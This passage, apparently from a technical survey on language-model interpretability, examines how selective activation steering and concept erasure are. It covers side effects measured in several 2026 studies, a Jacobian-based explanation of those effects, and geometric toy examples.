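Steering moved the target concepts. After the prompt "Once upon a time," Gemma normally continued with an anecdote about a box of pencils, but with the science feature turned up it wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. Steering also had an unexpected effect on other concepts. Selectivity divides the intended effect by the sum of the effects on seven to nine other values, so a score of 0.29 means that the side effects together were about 3.4 times as large as the intended effect, or on average 40% to 50% of it for each value. The best individual concepts did much better, with independence as high as 1.67. Raising the correlation to 0.9 increased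 some scores and decreased others.

Finally, the researchers steered two features in the same run and compared the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. The R² was 0.98 to 1.00 for every autoencoder and both models, including those with highly correlated training data. The researchers call features whose effects add in this way disjoint.

Features that count as disjoint under this test can still have side effects, because the test only checks whether their effects add up. Suppose one feature raises science by 2 and positive sentiment by 1, while another raises positive sentiment by 2 and science by 1. Steering both raises each by 3, exactly the sum, yet neither feature is selective. If everything after the edit were linear, any two features would pass, even two with the same direction. An R² near 1 therefore shows that the later layers responded almost linearly to these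 edits. Mueller and colleagues describe the features as acting on separate subspaces, which the test can't establish.

The choice of features could explain these results, since the feature that best detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen for their effect on the final probes. The effects became larger and slightly less selective. However, the steering scores cover only single autoencoder features, so they don't measure how well averaged concept vectors would have done on the same sentences.

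### Effects of later layers

The side effect of an edit depends on what the rest of the network does with it. Suppose an edit adds a small vector $v$ to one layer, and the network later judges concept $j$ by a linear readout with weights $r_j$. To a first approximation, the judgement changes by

$$r_j^{\top}J\,v$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the layers in between. The cosine between $v$ and the vector for concept $j$ ignores both $J$ and $r_j$. It gives the right answer only if the network happens to read the concept along the concept's own vector. Otherwise orthogonal vectors can produce side effects, and overlapping ones need not.

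With larger edits, $J$ changes from one input to another. If the original grid $(a,\ b)$ is followed by a unit that outputs $\max(0,\ a+b-1)$, the unit's output is 1 for red squares and 0 for everything else. Turning a blue square red raises the output by 1, but turning a blue circle red doesn't change it, even though colour and shape were orthogonal one layer earlier.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three language models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness, and had another model score the resulting text on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.007 for random directions.

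The cosine between two behaviours' vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. This is partly because cosine is symmetric and the effects are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. A low cosine with the vector for refusing harmful requests also did not indicate safety.

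Ong and colleagues then estimated the missing parts of the formula from ordinary text, without steering. They fitted a linear map from the steered layer to a later one in place of $J$, and trained a linear probe for each behaviour in place of $r_j$. For the largest predicted effects, the predictions had the right sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, higher than the cosine's 0.14 to 0.28 but far below the limit of 0.79 to 0.91 implied by repeated measurements. Replacing the fitted map with the real change in activations improved the predictions only modestly, so most of the error comes from the probes.

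Geometry does carry some information. *Stories in Space* offers a more favourable result.

*Stories in Space* (2026) reports that the distance between two concepts' centres in a learned map correlated with the effect of steering one on the other, at 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for story themes. Side effects can be smaller than the cosine similarity between two vectors would suggest. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a correlation of 0.60, but steering a model towards nervousness raised its nervousness score by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by only 15.4.

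An edit may also have no effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present at a layer but are not aligned with the model's output weights, so adding the difference between the group averages does nothing. Such an edit could look perfectly selective if the researcher measured only the side effects.

### Limits of the intervention tests

How selective an edit looks depends on its strength. Mueller and colleagues measured selectivity at five times a feature's normal maximum, where a model may behave in ways it never does on ordinary text. Ong and colleagues chose strengths more carefully. For each behaviour, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text did not degenerate, generated text at five strengths within it, and used the slope of the scores across those strengths. But the scores come from a language model judge, and blind human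 ratings reproduced its ordering for only four of fifteen headline behaviours.

Some side effects also follow from what the concepts mean. A more concise answer usually explains less, however the model represents concision and explanation. Ong and colleagues found that a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects. The same trade-off explained at most 10% of the variation between unsteered answers, so steering exaggerates the link, but the link is not purely a fault in the representation.

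Erasure has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a concept's role when the model encodes that concept redundantly. If BERT's predictions stay the same after one gender direction is removed, the model may still be using gender information from another direction.

Even a gentle edit can produce a representation that no real input would. In the tetrahedron $(a,\ b,\ ab)$, the vector from blue to red is (2, 0, 0). Adding it to a blue square, (−1, 1, −1), gives (1, 1, −1), whereas a real red square is at (1, 1, 1). Probes that read colour and shape from the first two coordinates would classify the result as a red square, so the edit would appear completely successful. But a later layer that uses the third coordinate would receive a combination that never occurred in training. In $(a+b,\ b)$, by contrast, adding the colour vector (2, 0) to a blue square, (0, 1), gives (2, 1), the representation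 of a real red square, even though the colour and shape vectors have a cosine of 0.71.

A balanced grid contains a real image for every edit that changes one concept value, which makes it easy to compare the edited representation with the real one. This is a stricter test than checking whether a probe detects the new value. In the steering experiments in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), a probe classified every edited example as having the new value, even as the researchers tied the concept more closely to the rest of the data. But the error relative to the correct result rose from 0.011 to 0.206.
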